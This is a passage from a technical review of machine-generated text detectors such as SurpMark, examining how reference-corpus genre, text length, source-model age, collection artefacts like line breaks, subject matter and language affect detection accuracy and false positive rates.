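Both of the clear losses came from using abstracts as the reference. Stories and reviews could stand in for each other, and either could stand in for abstracts, but abstracts were a poor substitute for them. Two other experiments point the same way:

- Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, trained classifiers on one kind of text and tested them on others. Classifiers trained on abstracts did worst, with an accuracy as low as 57% on news, while those trained on reviews or on questions and answers transferred to news better.
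- Wong and colleagues tried kNNProxy, which corrects a scoring model with stored machine texts, on genres missing from the store. They report F1, which combines the share of machine texts caught with the share of flags that are correct. Combined with Binoculars, a store of abstracts gave the lowest F1 on all three other genres (88–92%, compared with 90–94% for the other stores).

It is unclear why abstracts are a poor reference. Xia and colleagues suspected their frequent passive voice, but no single linguistic feature stayed significant after correcting for the number of features tested. My simpler guess is that abstracts are formulaic, so a corpus of them understates how surprising ordinary prose gets.

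The swap test is also less severe than the opening example, because Chen and Khisti replaced both corpora together. A genre that makes human and machine writing equally smooth shifts both tables, as in the last row of the earlier table, so the ranking stays the same, though the verdicts may change. With matching corpora, a threshold of zero reached 94–100% of the best possible F1 in four tests by Chen and Khisti. They don't report this figure for the swapped corpora, where a threshold of zero is most likely to fail.

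### More reference text and longer passages

SurpMark gains little accuracy beyond about 100 reference texts per corpus, apparently because that many texts already give precise estimates of its transition proportions. With 100 texts of 150 tokens and seven levels, each row of a transition table is estimated from about 2,100 transitions on average. A proportion of 20% then has a standard error of roughly 0.9 percentage points, which 1,200 texts would reduce to about 0.25 points.

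However, adding more text does not fix a mismatched corpus, because a larger corpus of the wrong kind only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong proportions. The two human corpora in the opening example differ by 7 points in one row and 19 in the other.

kNNProxy needs far more text because it has to find stored contexts similar to the one it is scoring. In Wong and colleagues' tests, its AUROC rose from 87.9% with 10,000 stored contexts to 94.3% with 6 million.

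SurpMark also does better on longer test texts, though on stories by Gemma-7B the gain stopped at about 250 tokens. Chen and Khisti found that more reference text allows a shorter test text at the same accuracy. This trade-off is limited, because the benefit of more reference text soon levels off and a short text contains few transitions, however good the tables are.

Thresholds are more sensitive to length than rankings are. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, consider a score that averages over tokens and has the same mean for human texts of any length. If a threshold gives an FPR of $\alpha$ at length $n_0$, then at length $n$ it gives

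$$\alpha(n) = 1 - \Phi\left(z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{n/n_0}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. Averages over fewer tokens vary more, so more human texts cross the line. At a quarter of the original length, an FPR of 1% becomes 12%.

Binoculars roughly follows this formula. A threshold meant to flag 5% of human texts at 200 tokens flagged 29.4% at 10 tokens, where the formula predicts 36%. For average log-probability, the rate fell to 1.0% because the mean for human texts dropped from −3.46 at 200 tokens to −5.48 at 10. Using a separate threshold for each length brought the average false positive rate to 5% for every detector and length.

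That fall in the mean probably affects SurpMark too. Tokens near the start of a passage have little context and are harder to predict, so a very short text contains a larger share of surprising tokens, whoever wrote it. A short machine text may therefore look human when compared with tables built from long passages. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect.

### Corpora that mix genres or source models

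A user who does not know the genre of incoming texts could build one reference corpus from several genres. Chen and Khisti tested SurpMark on mixtures of abstracts, stories, reviews and news, one source model at a time. They appear to have drawn the reference texts from the same mixtures. The table gives percentages.

| Source model | SurpMark, AUROC | Fast-DetectGPT, AUROC | Lastde++, AUROC | SurpMark, TPR at 5% FPR |
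|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 94.70 | 79.85 | 65.20 | 62.67 |
| Claude-Instant | 80.92 | 37.16 | 39.11 | 34.00 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 80.57 | 74.77 | 63.94 | 47.00 |

One averaged pair of tables evidently ranks texts from four genres well, but the TPRs are low. If scores followed normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 94.7% would imply a TPR of about 74% at 5% FPR, but the observed TPR was 63%. This may be because most of the false positives are human texts from the most predictable genre. Janga and Zhan measured a similar imbalance for average log-probability at 50 tokens, where a threshold set on pooled human texts flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news.

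Mixing source models within one genre also worked. The matching-corpus rows in the swap test come from mixed models and have AUROCs of 81–90%. Chen and Khisti name Llama-2-70B, Claude-Instant and GPT-3.5-Turbo as the source models for the swap test, but they add PaLM-2-Bison when they report the same figures as a mixed-generator test. On a Kaggle collection with texts by more than 15 models, SurpMark reached 96.2%, compared with 88.8% for Fast-DetectGPT.

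### Old reference models, new test texts

All of these source models are years old, and in each of these tests the same models generated both the machine corpus and the machine texts being tested. A real user's corpus will often come from older models than the text being checked. *DetectRL* (2024) lists its restriction to the models of its time as a limitation. Chen and Khisti report no experiment with an outdated machine corpus, so the best evidence comes from other kinds of detector.

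The most thorough test is Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They took 4,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had 23 model versions rewrite them. The versions were released between June 2023 and August 2026. They trained classifiers on text from some versions and tested them on text from others, with thresholds set to flag 1% of human abstracts.

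For 18 of the 20 later versions, classifiers trained only on the same vendor's earlier versions caught at least 85% of the rewrites. For the other two, GPT-5 and Meta's Muse-Glimmer, they caught only 26.6% and 3.8%. Classifiers trained on newer versions could also miss older ones. Those trained on any of the three latest OpenAI versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. A model's generation mattered more than its vendor. For example, a classifier trained on a late-2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, which another company released at about the same time.

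Nakajima and Mizuno found that transfer between two versions was worse the more their word frequencies differed, with a rank correlation of −0.85. SurpMark discards the words, so a change of vocabulary alone need not hurt it, but patterns of surprisal also change between generations. With tables built from GPT-J-6B's news texts, GPT-5-Chat's almost human share of surprising tokens would count as evidence of a human writer. This inference gives a reason to expect some loss of accuracy.

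Wong and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested kNNProxy with Binoculars and a store of texts by a model other than the one being detected. F1 was at least 95% on GPT-3.5, PaLM-2 and Llama-2, but only 68–76% on Claude-Instant. A store of texts from the same model family was not always better. In a test with Fast-DetectGPT, a store of GPT-4 texts gave a higher AUROC on two Claude 3 models (96.6% and 97.5%) than a store of Claude texts did (91.6% and 93.7%), although the stores may have differed in other ways.

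Detectors don't necessarily do worse on newer models. *LLMTrace* (2025) found that one of its trained detectors did better on them, and attributes this to a training set with few texts by small, old models. In *M4* (2023), a detector trained on ChatGPT's output from March 2023 still worked on its output from September. New model versions also affect detectors that don't use a corpus. *WaveDetect* (2026) found that across successive versions of four commercial models, Binoculars' AUROC changed by up to 8 points and Fast-DetectGPT's by up to 11.

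Adding text from every model to one corpus only partly solves the problem. Nakajima and Mizuno trained a single classifier on rewrites by all 23 versions, and it still missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, while a classifier trained on Muse-Glimmer alone missed under 3%. SurpMark's machine table is an average over many models, which can hide one that writes differently.

### Different human writers

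When Chen and Khisti swapped corpora, they changed the writers along with the genre, but they did not compare different kinds of people writing in the same genre, such as schoolchildren and academics writing essays. The two-level example shows how such a difference could affect detection. Suppose a person writes at the rates of the smoother human corpus, but the detector uses the original corpora. The log-likelihood ratio grows by 0.028 per transition on average in favour of a machine. After 100 transitions the odds are about 16 to 1 against this writer, and after 300 they are over 4,000 to 1. Longer texts usually make a detector more accurate, but with a mismatch like this they increase the odds in favour of the wrong answer.

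The real evidence is mixed. The two-sample tests that Song and colleagues compared with R-Detect gave badly wrong results on an unfamiliar set of human answers. But in *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, Gehring and Paaßen (2025) trained a classifier on one collection of student essays and tested it on others, and it separated human essays from fully generated ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of up to 99.8%. The collections came from American school pupils, British university students and users of an online essay forum. The differences between these groups evidently had little effect on the classifier's performance, though it learned from far more than patterns of surprisal.

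### What to match first

The likelihood ratio gives a reason to start with the human corpus. Let $Q$ be the human table and $P$ the machine table. If $Q$ is correct for the writer, the average score per transition of that person's text is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P}{Q}\right] = -D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) \le 0$$

whichever machine corpus the detector uses. A good human corpus therefore keeps human texts on the human side of zero on average, even if the machine corpus is out of date. An outdated machine corpus mostly costs missed machine texts. For anyone who considers a false accusation the worse error, this suggests the following order:

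1. **Language.** *M4* reports that a detector trained on English texts scored 98.6% on English and 57.7% on Urdu. That is a measurement on a trained detector. For SurpMark the need to match is an inference, but a safe one, because a scoring model's surprisals depend on how well it knows the language.
2. **Genre and kind of writer.** For SurpMark, the measured cost of a foreign genre is 0 to 5 points of AUROC. The larger risk is to the threshold, which Janga and Zhan measured on other scores. The importance of matching the writer is inferred. If no matching corpus exists, reviews or stories look like a better substitute than abstracts.
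3. **Source model.** The measurements come from other detectors and show little loss for most models and a collapse for a few. Since about 100 texts are enough for a table, a user can cheaply build a new one when an important model comes out, and keep the old ones for texts by older models.
4. **Length.** This comes last only because it is the easiest to match. A user can cut known human texts to the length of the text under test before setting the threshold.

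A user with few matching human texts should probably use them to set the threshold and build the tables from a larger, non-matching corpus, since the swap test suggests that this will mostly preserve the ranking. Janga and Zhan's method ranks a new text among known human ones and flags it if few enough of them look as machine-like. A false positive rate of 5% requires at least 19 known texts, and 1% requires 99. With only 19, the 5% limit holds on average over possible samples of known texts, but there is about a one in seven chance that the true rate for a particular sample exceeds 10%. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) states, for a similar method, that the guarantee also assumes the known texts and the new one come from the same distribution. A threshold set on writing from a different population therefore has no guarantee.

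## Can the way a corpus was collected pass for a difference in authorship?

Researchers usually take human texts from websites, PDF files or older datasets, and machine texts straight from a model's API. Each collection method leaves traces unrelated to authorship, such as line breaks or duplicated passages. A detector that compares a new text with two such corpora may score well by recognising these traces. It would then fail where all texts arrive the same way, as they do when a journal screens its submissions.

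Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, shows that a text's source alone can reveal whether a human or a machine wrote it. The study's corpus has 1,079 Russian texts by four language models and 803 human texts from before 2022. No source supplied both kinds of text, so a classifier given only the name of each text's source had a median AUROC of 100%, slightly above the 99.7% of a classifier that used 22 style features. At its normal threshold, the source-only classifier also flagged as machine-written every human text from a source absent from its training data.

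### Line breaks in scientific abstracts

Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, looked for traces of how texts were collected in ten sets of scientific texts from six published resources. They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on 27 surface features, including text length, punctuation rates and line breaks, none of which identifies a word. The classifier reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the human and machine classes) of 83.3% to 99.7%.

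On the three sets of arXiv abstracts, the rates of line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes were nearly enough to tell human from machine text, with AUROCs of 94% to 99.7%. The human abstracts had kept the line wrapping of their source, so a typical line was 76 characters long, compared with over six times that in the machine abstracts. In two of the sets, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with about 2% of machine abstracts. The paper's summary gives PDF extraction as the cause, but its main text attributes the wrapping to the traditional limit of 80 characters per line.

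When Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave all texts the same formatting, the classifier's macro-F1 fell to 73–75% on the arXiv sets but dropped by less than three points on the other seven. On three collections of abstracts with almost no formatting difference, macro-F1 stayed at 83–94%, mainly because the human and machine texts differed in average word length. They consider this a real difference in style, so a high score from surface features doesn't always indicate a collection artefact.

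### Changing the format but not the words

To test whether detectors respond to traces of how a corpus was collected, Voznyuk and Grabovoy created format counterfactuals, which are copies of a text with the same words but different formatting.

1. They measured line lengths, double spaces, quotation marks and dashes separately for the human and machine texts in each set. This gave a human and a machine formatting profile.
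2. They reformatted each machine text to match the human profile, and a program checked that every letter and digit was unchanged.
3. As a placebo, they also reformatted each machine text to match the machine profile.
4. They took the machine texts that the detector had originally caught, and counted how many now passed as human under each profile.

The net artifact reliance score is the share that passed with human formatting minus the share that passed with the placebo. Without the placebo, a detector whose output changes erratically after any reformatting would seem to rely on human formatting specifically.

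They tested three public detectors, none of them trained on these benchmarks. One came with the HC3 collection of human and ChatGPT answers, one was OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, and the third was RADAR, which its developers trained against a paraphrasing model. The table gives the range over the three arXiv sets.

| Detector | Machine texts caught originally | Net share of those reversed | Net drop in machine score, all machine texts |
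|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 detector | 32–44% | 42–58% | 0.20 to 0.27 |
| GPT-2 detector | 38–51% | 23–35% | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| RADAR | 23–33% | 5–18% | −0.02 to 0.01 |

According to the paper's summary, re-wrapping reverses 20–27% of one detector's correct decisions, but the detailed results show 42–58% for the HC3 detector. The lower figures match the average drop in that detector's score, which runs from 0 to 1. The average drop is the safer measure because it covers all machine texts, including the majority that the detector missed even before re-wrapping.

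One set of paper introductions provided a good check because it had the opposite formatting difference, with line breaks in about 24% of the machine introductions and none of the human ones. On this set, human formatting reversed 7.9% of the HC3 detector's correct decisions and machine formatting reversed 41.8%, for a net score of −33.9%. If the detector were merely unstable, the sign of the score would not depend on which class had the line breaks.

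Line breaks can only affect a detector whose tokenizer keeps them. RoBERTa's tokenizer does, and RoBERTa classifiers trained on the arXiv sets reached a macro-F1 of over 99% on held-out texts from the same sets. DeBERTa, a similar model whose tokenizer discards line breaks, reached 69–77%. On four benchmarks without the formatting difference, the same RoBERTa classifiers scored 33.3%, the score a classifier gets by giving every text the same label. Training on normalised text raised this to 65.2%.

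### Sentences that appear twice

Repeated sentences were the clearest trace of how the texts in Kirichenko's corpus were collected. In 97 human texts, more than a tenth of the sentences were verbatim repeats, mostly because of faulty extraction from web pages. No machine text contained any verbatim repeats. Cleaning reduced the number of such human texts from 97 to 17. Of those 17, ten still had extraction faults, four had genuine repeats such as a bibliography printed twice, and three remained unexplained.

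Kirichenko then altered 60 texts in ten ways and ran each through every version of the style classifier that had not trained on it, which gave 464 verdicts per alteration. Duplicating sentences, which lengthened the texts by about a quarter, reversed 109 verdicts, all from machine to human. Shortening the texts by a similar amount reversed only four, so length was not the main cause. One of the classifier's features measures how much the similarity between neighbouring sentences varies. This variation was higher in the human training texts, and placing identical sentences side by side raised it sharply.

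However, repeats did not always make a text look human to the classifier. Before the cleaning, it flagged about half of the human texts with many repeats as machine-written, compared with 12% of the other human texts.

In another case, removing the marks for bold type from one machine text changed the verdict, although all 14,485 characters of the cleaned text stayed the same. The preparation software had used those marks to recognise headings and keep them apart from the running prose. Without them, it counted the headings as prose, and the estimated probability of machine authorship fell from at least 97% to at most 23% in all six versions of the classifier that applied.

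### Matched texts can still carry traces

One remedy is to pair each human text with a machine text on the same subject. Zhou and Zhan (2026) did this in *CrisisFake* with 3,000 social media posts about disasters. They reduced each human post to a list of facts and had a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B write a new post from the list. They also made a proofread version of each human post and an emotional version of each machine post. Human reviewers checked the results for leaked labels and other faults.

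Even so, seven surface features separated the original human posts from the factual machine posts with an AUROC of 78.4%. One was a stray retweet marker, which appeared in 10.8% of machine posts and no human ones. The cleaning had caused this by deleting invented user names from machine posts but leaving the "RT" in front of them. User mentions appeared in 43% of the human posts and 6% of the machine posts.

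A detector that Zhou and Zhan had adapted to disaster posts scored 73.3% on the same comparison. Its score fell to 59.4% after they removed the surface differences and retrained it, a loss of about 60% of its advantage over guessing. Some of what they removed, such as hashtags, may reflect real differences in how people and models write posts, so 60% is an upper estimate of the share that came from how the dataset was built.

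These differences did not help Fast-DetectGPT or Binoculars. Across all four versions of the posts and five families of scoring models, their AUROCs ranged from 42% to 52%. The posts averaged only 13 to 17 words, though, so this result is weak evidence about longer texts.

### Which traces would reach a training-free comparison?

These studies mostly tested trained classifiers, which can count line breaks or headings directly. A detector based on surprisal responds to a trace only if the trace changes the tokens or their probabilities. The table applies this to average surprisal and to SurpMark, and every entry for SurpMark is an inference.

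| Trace | Average surprisal | SurpMark |
|---|---|---|
| Line breaks, double spaces | Affected if the tokenizer keeps them (inferred) | Affected on the same condition |
| Repeated sentences | Affected (tested) | Affected |
| Different text lengths | Affected in short texts (tested) | Probably affected in short texts |
| Opening shared with the prompt | Affected (inferred) | Affected |
| Dash style | Hardly affected (tested) | Probably hardly affected |
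| Bold type, headings | Hardly affected if removed first (tested) | Hardly affected if removed first |
| Name of the source | Not affected | Not affected |

GPT-2 Large, SurpMark's usual scoring model, keeps line breaks because it has the same kind of tokenizer as RoBERTa. A break in the middle of a sentence is hard to predict. In the invented two-level tables used earlier to explain SurpMark's score, inserting a surprising token between two predictable ones lowers the log-likelihood ratio by 0.17. A 100-token text wrapped at 76 characters has about six breaks, which would lower the example text's ratio from 2.5 to about 1.5 and the odds of machine authorship from 12:1 to about 4:1.

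Kirichenko also measured average surprisal under an open Russian model. Duplicating sentences changed it by 0.44 in the median text, compared with 0.16 for shortening and 0.002 for replacing dashes. The published figures do not show whether surprisal rose or fell, but repetition should lower it, because a sentence is easier to predict when it has already appeared in the text. One human news text with many repeats had an average surprisal of 0.89, against a corpus median of 3.09. Repeats would make a text look machine-written by this measure, although duplicated sentences made texts look human to the style classifier. In the two-level example, a repeated sentence of 20 predictable tokens would add about 2.1 to the ratio in favour of a machine.

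**Length.** Chen and Khisti matched the lengths of the two classes where they generated the machine texts themselves. In other collections, one class may have shorter texts, and hard-to-predict opening tokens would make up a larger share of those texts.

If the 30-token human opening used as the prompt stays in the machine text, up to a fifth of a 150-token passage is identical in both classes, which makes detection harder. If the opening is removed, the human text starts at the beginning of a story but the machine text starts in the middle, and the machine text's first words may be surprising only because their context is missing. Scoring both texts from token 31, with the opening supplied as context, would avoid both problems.

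A detector that uses a fixed formula benefits from a trace of how the corpus was collected only if the trace happens to push the score in the right direction. Of the ten scientific sets, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT both did worst on the three with the strongest formatting difference, where Binoculars had macro-F1 scores of 70–74% and Fast-DetectGPT 79–87%. Voznyuk and Grabovoy did not run the reformatting test on these two detectors, but the scores suggest that line breaks gave them little help.

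SurpMark uses its reference corpora to determine which patterns count as human and which as machine, so a trace of the collection process that appears in most of the human texts becomes part of the human table and counts as evidence of a human writer. A rare trace matters less because the table averages over the whole corpus. Repeats in 17 of 803 human texts would barely change the table, while line breaks in every human abstract would change it more.

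This makes SurpMark's lead on GPT-5-Chat harder to interpret. Either a real difference in the order of surprisal or a collection artefact would give a detector with reference corpora an advantage over fixed formulas. Chen and Khisti argue from their reference-swap results that SurpMark does not depend on artefacts of one subject area. But those corpora all came from the same benchmark, so the swap would not have removed an artefact common to its genres. There is no direct evidence of such an artefact, and SurpMark's good results on several separately collected datasets make it less likely that one artefact explains them all.

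### How to check a pair of corpora

The best protection is to collect human and machine texts from the same source in the same way. If the human texts come from web pages, for example, a researcher can put the machine texts in the same page template and extract both with the same program. Kirichenko also concludes that future tests need sources that supply both kinds of text.

Normalising the format takes less work. Before scoring, the same program should collapse line breaks and repeated spaces, standardise quotation marks and remove markup from both corpora and every text under test. Cleaning can create new traces, as the stray retweet markers show, so the check for surface differences has to come afterwards. Voznyuk and Grabovoy recommend publishing the score of a surface-feature classifier with every dataset. Across their ten datasets, the HC3 detector tended to rely more on formatting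 where this score was higher (rank correlation 0.94). The score did not predict how badly newly trained detectors would do on other benchmarks.

Paired texts are useful for keeping subject and length equal, but they need the same cleaning and the same check.

Texts from before 2022 are a useful control because they are very unlikely to come from a modern chatbot, so nearly every flag on them is a false positive. But the scoring model may have read them in training, which risks the false positives described earlier, and if they are compared with new machine texts, the two groups differ in date as well as authorship.

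Old human texts also allow a direct test of the collection route. A researcher could extract the same articles once from PDF files and once from web pages, then use one version as the human corpus and the other in place of the machine corpus. The test texts would be other articles, also extracted both ways. Since people wrote all of them, the AUROC should be close to 50%, and a clearly higher value would mean that the detector separates texts by collection route.

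## In which subjects and languages do the detectors fail?

A threshold for a surprisal-based score works only for human writing about as predictable as the texts used to set it. Hospital notes, statutes and encyclopedia entries repeat stock phrases, so a general scoring model predicts them well and they can look machine-written. Jargon or a language that the model predicts poorly can make machine text look human.

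In *DivScore*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) measured how much human prose varies in this respect. They took 1,000 human texts of each of four kinds, had four language models write counterparts, and computed the average entropy of each text under a general-purpose Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. Detectors treat low entropy as a sign of machine text. The last column below estimates, assuming normal distributions, how many human texts a detector would flag with a threshold of 1.53, which is halfway between the human and machine averages for biomedical answers.

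| Texts | Human average | Machine average | Human texts flagged at 1.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about biomedical papers | 2.07 | 0.99 | 9% |
| Legal questions and answers from a web forum | 1.72 | 1.13 | 27% |
| Australian statutes and judgments | 1.35 | 1.12 | 73% |
| Hospital notes | 1.24 | 0.98 | 97% |

The machine averages hardly vary, but the human averages do. A threshold that is tolerable for biomedical answers would flag nearly every human-written hospital note. A threshold of 1.11, halfway between the human and machine averages for hospital notes, would miss more than half of the machine texts in both legal collections.

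### Law and medicine

Anyone with known human texts from the right subject can correct a misplaced threshold, but moving the threshold doesn't help when the score also ranks the texts within a subject wrongly. The next table gives Binoculars' AUROC in percent on the same four collections.

| Source model | Biomedical answers | Legal forum | Australian law | Hospital notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.4 | 95.1 | 38.5 | 98.3 |
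| o3-mini | 84.6 | 82.4 | 57.4 | 94.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.2 | 87.9 | 54.6 | 89.1 |

On hospital notes, the ranking of human and machine text is fairly good, so the main risk is a badly chosen threshold. On Australian law, Binoculars tended to rate human documents as more machine-like than GPT-4o's, yet it separated the same human documents from DeepSeek-V3's almost perfectly. Predictable human prose therefore explains only part of the failure, and the source model matters as much as the subject.

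Chen and colleagues offer a theorem that takes the source model into account. Let $P$ be the distribution of human text, $Q'$ that of the source model and $Q$ that of the scoring model. They argue that the AUROC of a detector based on the scoring model's probabilities rises with

$$\delta_{KL} = D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q') - D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, Q')$$

The first term measures how far human writing is from the source model's, and the second measures how far the scoring model is from the source model. With invented numbers, the terms for general prose might be 0.5 and 0.1, a difference of 0.4. In law, a capable source model may write much like a lawyer (0.2) while a small scoring model is weaker on legal text (0.3), a difference of −0.1.

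This intuition is useful, but it can't hold in general. Suppose the scoring model is also the source model, and it writes one sentence 60% of the time and another 40%, while people always write the first. Then $\delta_{KL}$ is 0.51, which by that reasoning should mean good detection. But human text is never less probable than machine text, so log-probability has an AUROC of 30%. Legal boilerplate may be close to this case.

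The remedy that Chen and colleagues propose, also called DivScore, aims to shrink the second term. They had DeepSeek-R1 answer medical and legal questions, starting from about 46,000 existing ones, and fine-tuned the Mistral model on the answers. If $M$ is the original model and $M^*$ the fine-tuned one, the score of a text $x$ is

$$D(x) = \frac{H_{M^*}(x)}{CE_{M,M^*}(x)}$$

The numerator is the average entropy of the fine-tuned model's predictions. The denominator is the cross-entropy, which is high where the two models disagree. As expected, after fine-tuning, machine texts had a lower average numerator than human texts (0.41 versus 0.92) and a higher average denominator (4.33 versus 3.64). The average score was 0.10 for machine texts and 0.26 for human texts.

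DivScore's AUROC averaged 99.7% over all 16 combinations of source model and collection, compared with 85.4% for Binoculars. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its true positive rate was 90%, compared with 26% for Binoculars, but it caught only 43% of o3-mini's Australian legal texts. Each collection had 1,000 human texts, so a false positive rate of 0.1% means one human text wrongly flagged.

Some of the details make it doubtful that knowledge of law or medicine is the main ingredient:

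- Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's answers improved AUROC by 7.1% over the same formula with an ordinary instruction-trained Mistral model. About half of the gain over Binoculars therefore came from the different formula and scoring models.
- A version fine-tuned only on medical answers did as well on Australian law as one fine-tuned only on legal answers. Both scored between 98.5% and 99.5%.
- Fine-tuning on human medical and legal texts gave worse results than no fine-tuning at all, probably because it made human writing more predictable to the model.

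The fine-tuned model seems to have learned mostly how language models write formal answers. Chen and colleagues call their method zero-shot because it needs no labelled examples, but it involves training a large network on machine text.

### Encyclopedia entries

Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026), in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, tested trained detectors rather than training-free ones. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on a varied collection of Reddit posts, web text and output from older language models. At the default threshold, it flagged 339 of 2,000 human-written Wikipedia introductions (17%) as machine-written, but only 1 of 1,199 human news articles (0.08%).

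The same threshold was too strict for news and too lenient for Wikipedia. On news, the detector caught only 48% of machine articles although its AUROC was 99.5%, so a less strict threshold would have caught far more with few extra false positives. On Wikipedia, its AUROC was 90.8%, and any threshold that removed most of the false positives would also have missed many machine texts.

The two tests also used different source models. Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma wrote the news articles, and an old GPT-3 model wrote the encyclopedia entries. This makes the two AUROCs hard to compare, but it can't explain the false positives, which depend only on the human texts and the threshold.

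Morloher and colleagues blame the "low burstiness" of formal writing, meaning that its predictability varies little between sentences, but they did not measure it. Their word-by-word analysis of one flagged entry found that "John", "original" and "an" pushed the verdict towards machine, which is little evidence for any explanation. The training data clearly matter too, since the same network flagged 43% of the human news articles when it was trained on a question-and-answer collection.

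Training-free scores can have the same problem, as Janga and Zhan's pooled threshold did. The scoring model's prior exposure to Wikipedia may make it worse.

### Student essays and second-language writers

Gehring and Paaßen also compared several detectors on their three essay collections, which come from the online forum (AAE), the British universities (BAWE) and the American schools (PERSUADE). The collections contain 916 human essays written before ChatGPT, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B wrote the machine versions. The table gives AUROC in percent. Ghostbuster is a trained detector that uses token probabilities.

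| Detector | AAE | BAWE | PERSUADE | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 88.0 | 92.8 | 84.4 | 8.4 |
| DetectGPT | 84.0 | 80.6 | 77.2 | 6.8 |
| Ghostbuster | 79.2 | 86.1 | 74.5 | 11.6 |
| RoBERTa trained on AAE | 80.3 | 87.5 | 85.0 | 7.2 |
| RoBERTa trained on BAWE | 56.0 | 79.7 | 66.2 | 23.7 |
| RoBERTa trained on PERSUADE | 70.2 | 79.8 | 90.4 | 20.2 |

These figures are lower than in a plain comparison of human and machine essays, because Gehring and Paaßen treated a student's essay as acceptable even if a language model had revised it. The training-free detectors performed more consistently than most of the trained ones, although the classifier trained on AAE was at least as consistent.

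AUROC understates the variation between corpora that a teacher would notice. At an FPR of 5%, Fast-DetectGPT caught 67% of the unacceptable essays in BAWE, 49% in AAE and 31% in PERSUADE. The PERSUADE figure is the least certain because that corpus contributed only 75 human essays.

The subject of an essay made less difference. AUROC in BAWE, averaged over all detectors, was between 81% and 83% for each of four broad groups of disciplines. Among disciplines with 25 essays, philosophy was the hardest at 75%. Law essays, at 82%, were no harder than average, but Binoculars failed on Australian statutes and judgments for three of four source models, so the kind of document probably matters more than its topic.

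People with a small vocabulary in a second language may write predictable prose, and a threshold set on fluent writers would then flag too much of it. Many AAE essays answer questions from IELTS, an English test taken largely by second-language speakers, so the corpus probably includes many such writers. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on AAE was between its results on the other two corpora, which is mildly reassuring about how well it ranks machine text against human text. But Gehring and Paaßen did not compare writers by first language or report false positive rates for each corpus at one shared threshold, so their results don't show whether second-language writers face more false accusations.

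### Texts of 50 tokens

In *Short-PHD*, Wei, Mao and colleagues (2025) cut human and machine texts to 50 tokens, about two or three sentences. The human texts were how-to articles and answers from a Reddit forum. With Llama-3-8B as the scoring model and GPT-4o as the source model, perplexity had an AUROC of 63% on the articles and 73% on the answers. DetectGPT had an AUROC of 59% on the articles but only 27% on the answers, where it usually rated human text as more likely to be machine-written than GPT-4o's text.

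Their own method uses the shape of the text's internal representation in place of next-token probabilities. A language model turns each token into a point in a space with many dimensions. The method links $n$ of these points with the shortest possible tree, raises the length of each link to a power $\alpha$ and adds up the results to get $E$. Repeating this for different values of $n$ gives an estimate of the text's dimension $d$, since

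$$\log E \approx \left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{d}\right)\log n + \text{constant}$$

Human text tends to have a higher dimension than machine text. In two collections that Wei and colleagues examined, human texts averaged 10 to 11 and machine texts about 9. If $\alpha$ is 1, a dimension of 10 corresponds to a slope of 0.900 and a dimension of 9 to a slope of 0.889. A short text has too few points to measure the slope that precisely.

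Wei and colleagues therefore put an unrelated passage in front of the text, which adds points and makes the slope more stable. They repeat this with 12 passages and average the results. On GPT-4o's 50-token texts, this raised the AUROC from 63% to 79% for the articles and from 66% to 86% for the answers. They report only AUROC at this length, so the method's performance at a low false positive rate is unknown.

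Short texts can still contain enough evidence for a trained detector to work well. A Mistral-7B classifier that *LLMTrace* trained on English texts caught 95% of machine texts under 100 words at a false positive rate of 1%. This is a favourable case, because the test texts came from the same collection as the training data.

### Russian, German and Chinese

*LLMTrace* also tested training-free detectors on English and Russian texts by 38 language models. The models wrote new texts based on human ones, or shortened, expanded or restyled existing texts. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT used their default thresholds, which their developers had tuned on English. All figures are percentages.

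| Detector | Measure | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | Accuracy | 60.3 | 41.2 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Accuracy | 68.9 | 64.3 |
| DetectGPT | AUROC | 61.3 | 58.8 |
| Mistral-7B trained on both languages | Accuracy | 98.5 | 98.4 |

About 60% of the texts are machine-written, so a detector that flagged everything would have an accuracy of about 60%. Binoculars had an F1 of 2.2% on Russian machine texts, which implies that it caught only about 1% of them. Fast-DetectGPT made the opposite error, and its accuracy and F1 scores imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 40% of Russian human texts, compared with roughly 15% of English ones.

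SurpMark did much better outside English. Chen and Khisti tested it on German news-translation texts, with GPT-4o-mini as the source model, and on Chinese answers about psychology, medicine and general questions, with ChatGPT as the source model. The reference corpora were in the same language as the tested texts. SurpMark had the highest AUROC on all four sets. On the Chinese psychology answers, the share of machine texts caught was as follows.

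| Detector | At 1% FPR | At 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| SurpMark | 90% | 97% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 26% | 40% |
| Lastde++ | 22% | 31% |

The contrast with Russian has several possible causes.

Training-free detectors perform poorly on the LLMTrace texts even in English, which means that much of their failure on the Russian ones is not caused by the language. The Chinese texts are plain answers by one early chatbot, which should be easier to recognise than LLMTrace's rewritten texts by 38 models.

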